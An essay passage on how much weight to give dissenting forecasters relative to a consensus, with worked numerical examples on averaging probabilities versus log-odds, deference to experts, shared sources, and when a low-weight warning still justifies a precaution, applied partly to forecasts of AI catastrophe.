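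A dissenter can make a crowd's forecast more accurate while scoring worse than the rest of the crowd. Suppose four people give an event a 20% chance and a fifth says 60%, which raises the group's average from 20% to 28%. The fifth person can expect a better score than the others only if the true chance is above 40%. But including that person improves the group's expected score if the true chance is above 24%.

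The same reasoning gives the best weight for a dissenter in a simple average with the consensus. If d is the typical size of the disagreement and g is the dissenter's true average gain over the consensus, the weight is

1/2 + g / (2d²)

A forecaster who differs from the consensus by 0.3 and has the same average score deserves half the weight. If they score worse than the consensus by 0.054 per question, they still deserve a fifth. Their weight reaches zero only when they score worse by 0.09, the expected gap if the consensus is exactly right every time.

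Estimating g from a short record gives a very uncertain weight, with a standard deviation of up to 0.33 over 25 questions, so the estimate needs shrinking before use.

Weighting forecasters by past results works when there are enough results to go on. In Metaculus' summer 2026 contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the top ten trailed by 0.26. The larger gap is roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 44% chance when the professionals gave it 50%.

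Markets automatically give some extra weight to people who keep winning, because they have more money to bet. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports research by Theis Ingerslev Jensen and others that attributes the market's accuracy to 3% of traders. If that is right, beating a market price means beating this skilled minority, which is much harder than beating the average trader. A panel's median weights everyone equally, so a dissenter may have more room to improve on it.

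### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose the consensus gives a catastrophe a 2% chance, a dissenter gives it 40%, and a listener decides to give the dissenter a weight of 0.2. Averaging the probabilities gives

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%

The listener could instead average the log-odds, which are −3.89 for 2% and −0.41 for 40%. The weighted average is −3.19, which converts back to about 4%. The table adds a sceptic, also given a weight of 0.2, who forecasts 0.1% when the consensus is 25%.

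| Consensus | Dissenter | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 20% | 9.4% |

When every forecast is below 50%, averaging probabilities always gives a higher answer than averaging log-odds. An alarmed dissenter can raise the average probability a lot, but a sceptic who says 0.1% lowers it barely more than one who says 1%. Averaging log-odds responds less to the alarmed dissenter and more to the difference between the sceptics. Listeners who choose the method after seeing the forecasts can therefore favour either camp, so they should choose it beforehand and use it for both.

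Averaging probabilities makes sense if one forecaster has the right theory and the other doesn't. The weight of 0.2 is then the chance that the dissenter's theory is right. Averaging log-odds makes sense if both forecasts are imperfect readings of the same evidence and the truth probably lies between them. Another advantage of averaging log-odds is that if both forecasters learn something that triples their odds, the combined odds triple too. Its weakness is that a forecast of exactly 0% forces the result to 0%, however little weight it has.

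Disagreement about AI catastrophe is largely about which theory is right, for example on whether very capable systems will seek power. That favours averaging probabilities, but it also makes it harder to decide how much weight a dissenting forecast should get, because a Brier record on benchmark questions doesn't give the chance that someone's theory of power-seeking is right.

### The case for deferring, and against it

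Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biosecurity, argued in the 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should nearly always adopt the view of the relevant experts, because someone who disagrees with equally informed people has no special reason to think the others made the mistake. Lewis separates a person's own impression of the evidence from their considered view, which takes everyone else's impression into account. People can still state and defend their impression, as long as they bet on their considered view. This answers the worry that a consensus would contain very little information if everyone copied everyone else.

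The evidence mostly supports Lewis on ordinary questions. Consensus forecasts are well calibrated, and in the 2022 tournament the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. On AI risk, it is hard to decide whom to defer to. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and its AI experts put it at 3%, while the AI safety specialists at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. Someone who wants to defer still has to choose among these groups or weight them, and can't make that choice entirely by relying on other people's opinions.

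Yudkowsky replied to this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, arguing that a consensus can be predictably wrong when nobody who knows better gains anything by correcting it. His main example is Japan's central bank, which he thought had kept money too tight for years. Outsiders could see the mistake but couldn't profit from fixing it, and the people in charge didn't suffer the consequences.

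This test is useful, and forecasts of AI catastrophe fail it because nobody can profit from correctly predicting extinction. But the test doesn't show which way the consensus is wrong. The summit's attendees face no correction either, and neither does Yudkowsky, whose early forecasts Garfinkel has criticised. Incentives also don't always remove a bias. Forecasts on the platforms in Gilead's study overestimated conflicts and technology, even though traders on some of them could have made money from the error. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky was also siding with some economists against others, which takes much less confidence than rejecting all the experts.

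In a 2009 blog post, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky suggested finding controversies that are now settled, seeing which dissenters were right, and trusting those people more on open questions. The results depend heavily on which controversies are included. Someone who rejects every mainstream view gets a perfect score if the dissenters won every dispute on the list, but only two out of ten if the mainstream won the other eight. The opinions also have to date from before the answer was known, and people on both sides have to accept the answer. Physicists still dispute one of Yudkowsky's own examples, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

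Even a good record on other questions may not help much in judging someone's forecast about AI risk, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear link with views about long-term risk. Alexander considers it an open question how quickly AI systems' forecasting skill fades as questions become less like the ones they were tested on, and the same question applies to human forecasters.

Some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' views on AI deserve almost no weight. They would defer only to someone with a record on this very subject, or from a field like mathematics that reliably weeds out people who are wrong. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, and critics say that many of them don't know the arguments for danger and that the base rate of extinction from past technologies is irrelevant to something more like the arrival of a new intelligent species. Others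 reply that a catastrophe depends on regulation and the speed of adoption as well as on AI progress, and that nobody has a good record on all three.

The 2022 results allow a rough estimate of how far the poor record should count. Treated as one event, the four AI outcomes were a little under three times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. A listener who began by trusting both groups equally would move to about 74% for the experts. Taking the two medians for extinction from AI and averaging probabilities gives these results:

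| Weight on AI experts | Combined chance of extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 74% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 3% |

Ignoring the superforecasters completely less than doubles the estimate. The choice of experts matters far more, since the summit's attendees gave a figure eight times as high as the tournament's experts did, though for a broader outcome. The complaint about superforecasters has also weakened since 2022, because on some questions they now expect as much AI progress as the experts do.

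### Checking the argument instead of the person

A dissenter's reputation matters less when listeners can check the reasoning themselves. People can accept the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how good Alpöge's earlier judgment was, because independent mathematicians have checked it by computer. Anyone can also see from METR's data how fast time horizons have been doubling, whoever first extrapolated the trend.

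Most arguments about AI risk can be checked only partially. Suppose a listener finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, but also 30% of unsound ones. If 5% of unusual arguments are sound, a convincing one has only a 14% chance of being sound. The check triples the odds that the argument is sound, but the listener still has good reason to reject it. A computer check of a proof can be enough on its own because it almost never passes an unsound proof.

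The arguer's record still helps with the steps that a listener can't check, such as a claim about unpublished experiments. But if an argument seemed convincing partly because a famous forecaster made it, listeners should be careful not to count the record twice by giving the argument extra weight for it.

Several dissenters may also share one source. Suppose the consensus is 2% and three dissenters each have evidence that would triple the odds. If their evidence is separate, the odds rise by a factor of 27 and the chance becomes 36%. If all three are relying on the same essay, the odds only triple and the chance becomes 6%. The listener can ask each dissenter when they first reached their view and what they would believe if the essay turned out to be wrong.

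The consensus also needs to be checked for shared assumptions and sources. A hundred superforecasters who all start from the base rate of past extinctions, or a hundred safety researchers who learned the subject from the same few authors, should count as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

### Acting on a forecast that gets little weight

A warning can be worth acting on even if the dissenter is probably wrong. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 units and a precaution would prevent it completely. The precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss, which is 1 unit for each percentage point of the disaster's probability. The table uses the two dissenters from the earlier example, each with a weight of 0.2.

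| Dissenter | Cost of precaution | Expected loss, consensus only | Expected loss, probabilities averaged | Expected loss, log-odds averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed (40% against 2%) | 3 | 2 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Sceptical (0.1% against 25%) | 22 | 25 | 20 | 9.4 |

In both rows, the listener thinks the consensus is four times as credible as the dissenter, yet the dissenter changes the decision. In the first row, the cheap precaution isn't worth buying on the consensus forecast alone, but it is if the listener gives the alarmed dissenter a little weight, whichever way they combine the forecasts. In the second row, the consensus favours an expensive precaution, but a little weight on the sceptic is enough to show that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

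The dissenter changes the decision only because the cost of the precaution falls between two estimates of the expected loss. If the first precaution had cost 1 unit, the consensus would already have justified it. If it had cost 15, neither method of averaging would have justified it. People who disagree about how much to trust a dissenter can therefore often agree on what to do, so it makes sense to check for agreement before arguing about the weight. Real precautions seldom work completely, and one that prevents only half of the disasters is worth half as much as one that prevents them all. Some precautions also cause harm.

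Listeners can guard against people who demand precautions just by predicting something terrible enough if they give equal weight to equally credible warnings and then count how many come true. Fifty warnings like the one in the first row should be followed by about five disasters if the combined probability of 9.6% is right, and by one if the consensus figure of 2% is right. If only one disaster follows, a weight of 0.2 was too high for people of that kind, and the next warning should get less. Listeners can check their trust in sceptics the same way, by counting how often a danger that sceptics had dismissed turned out to be real.
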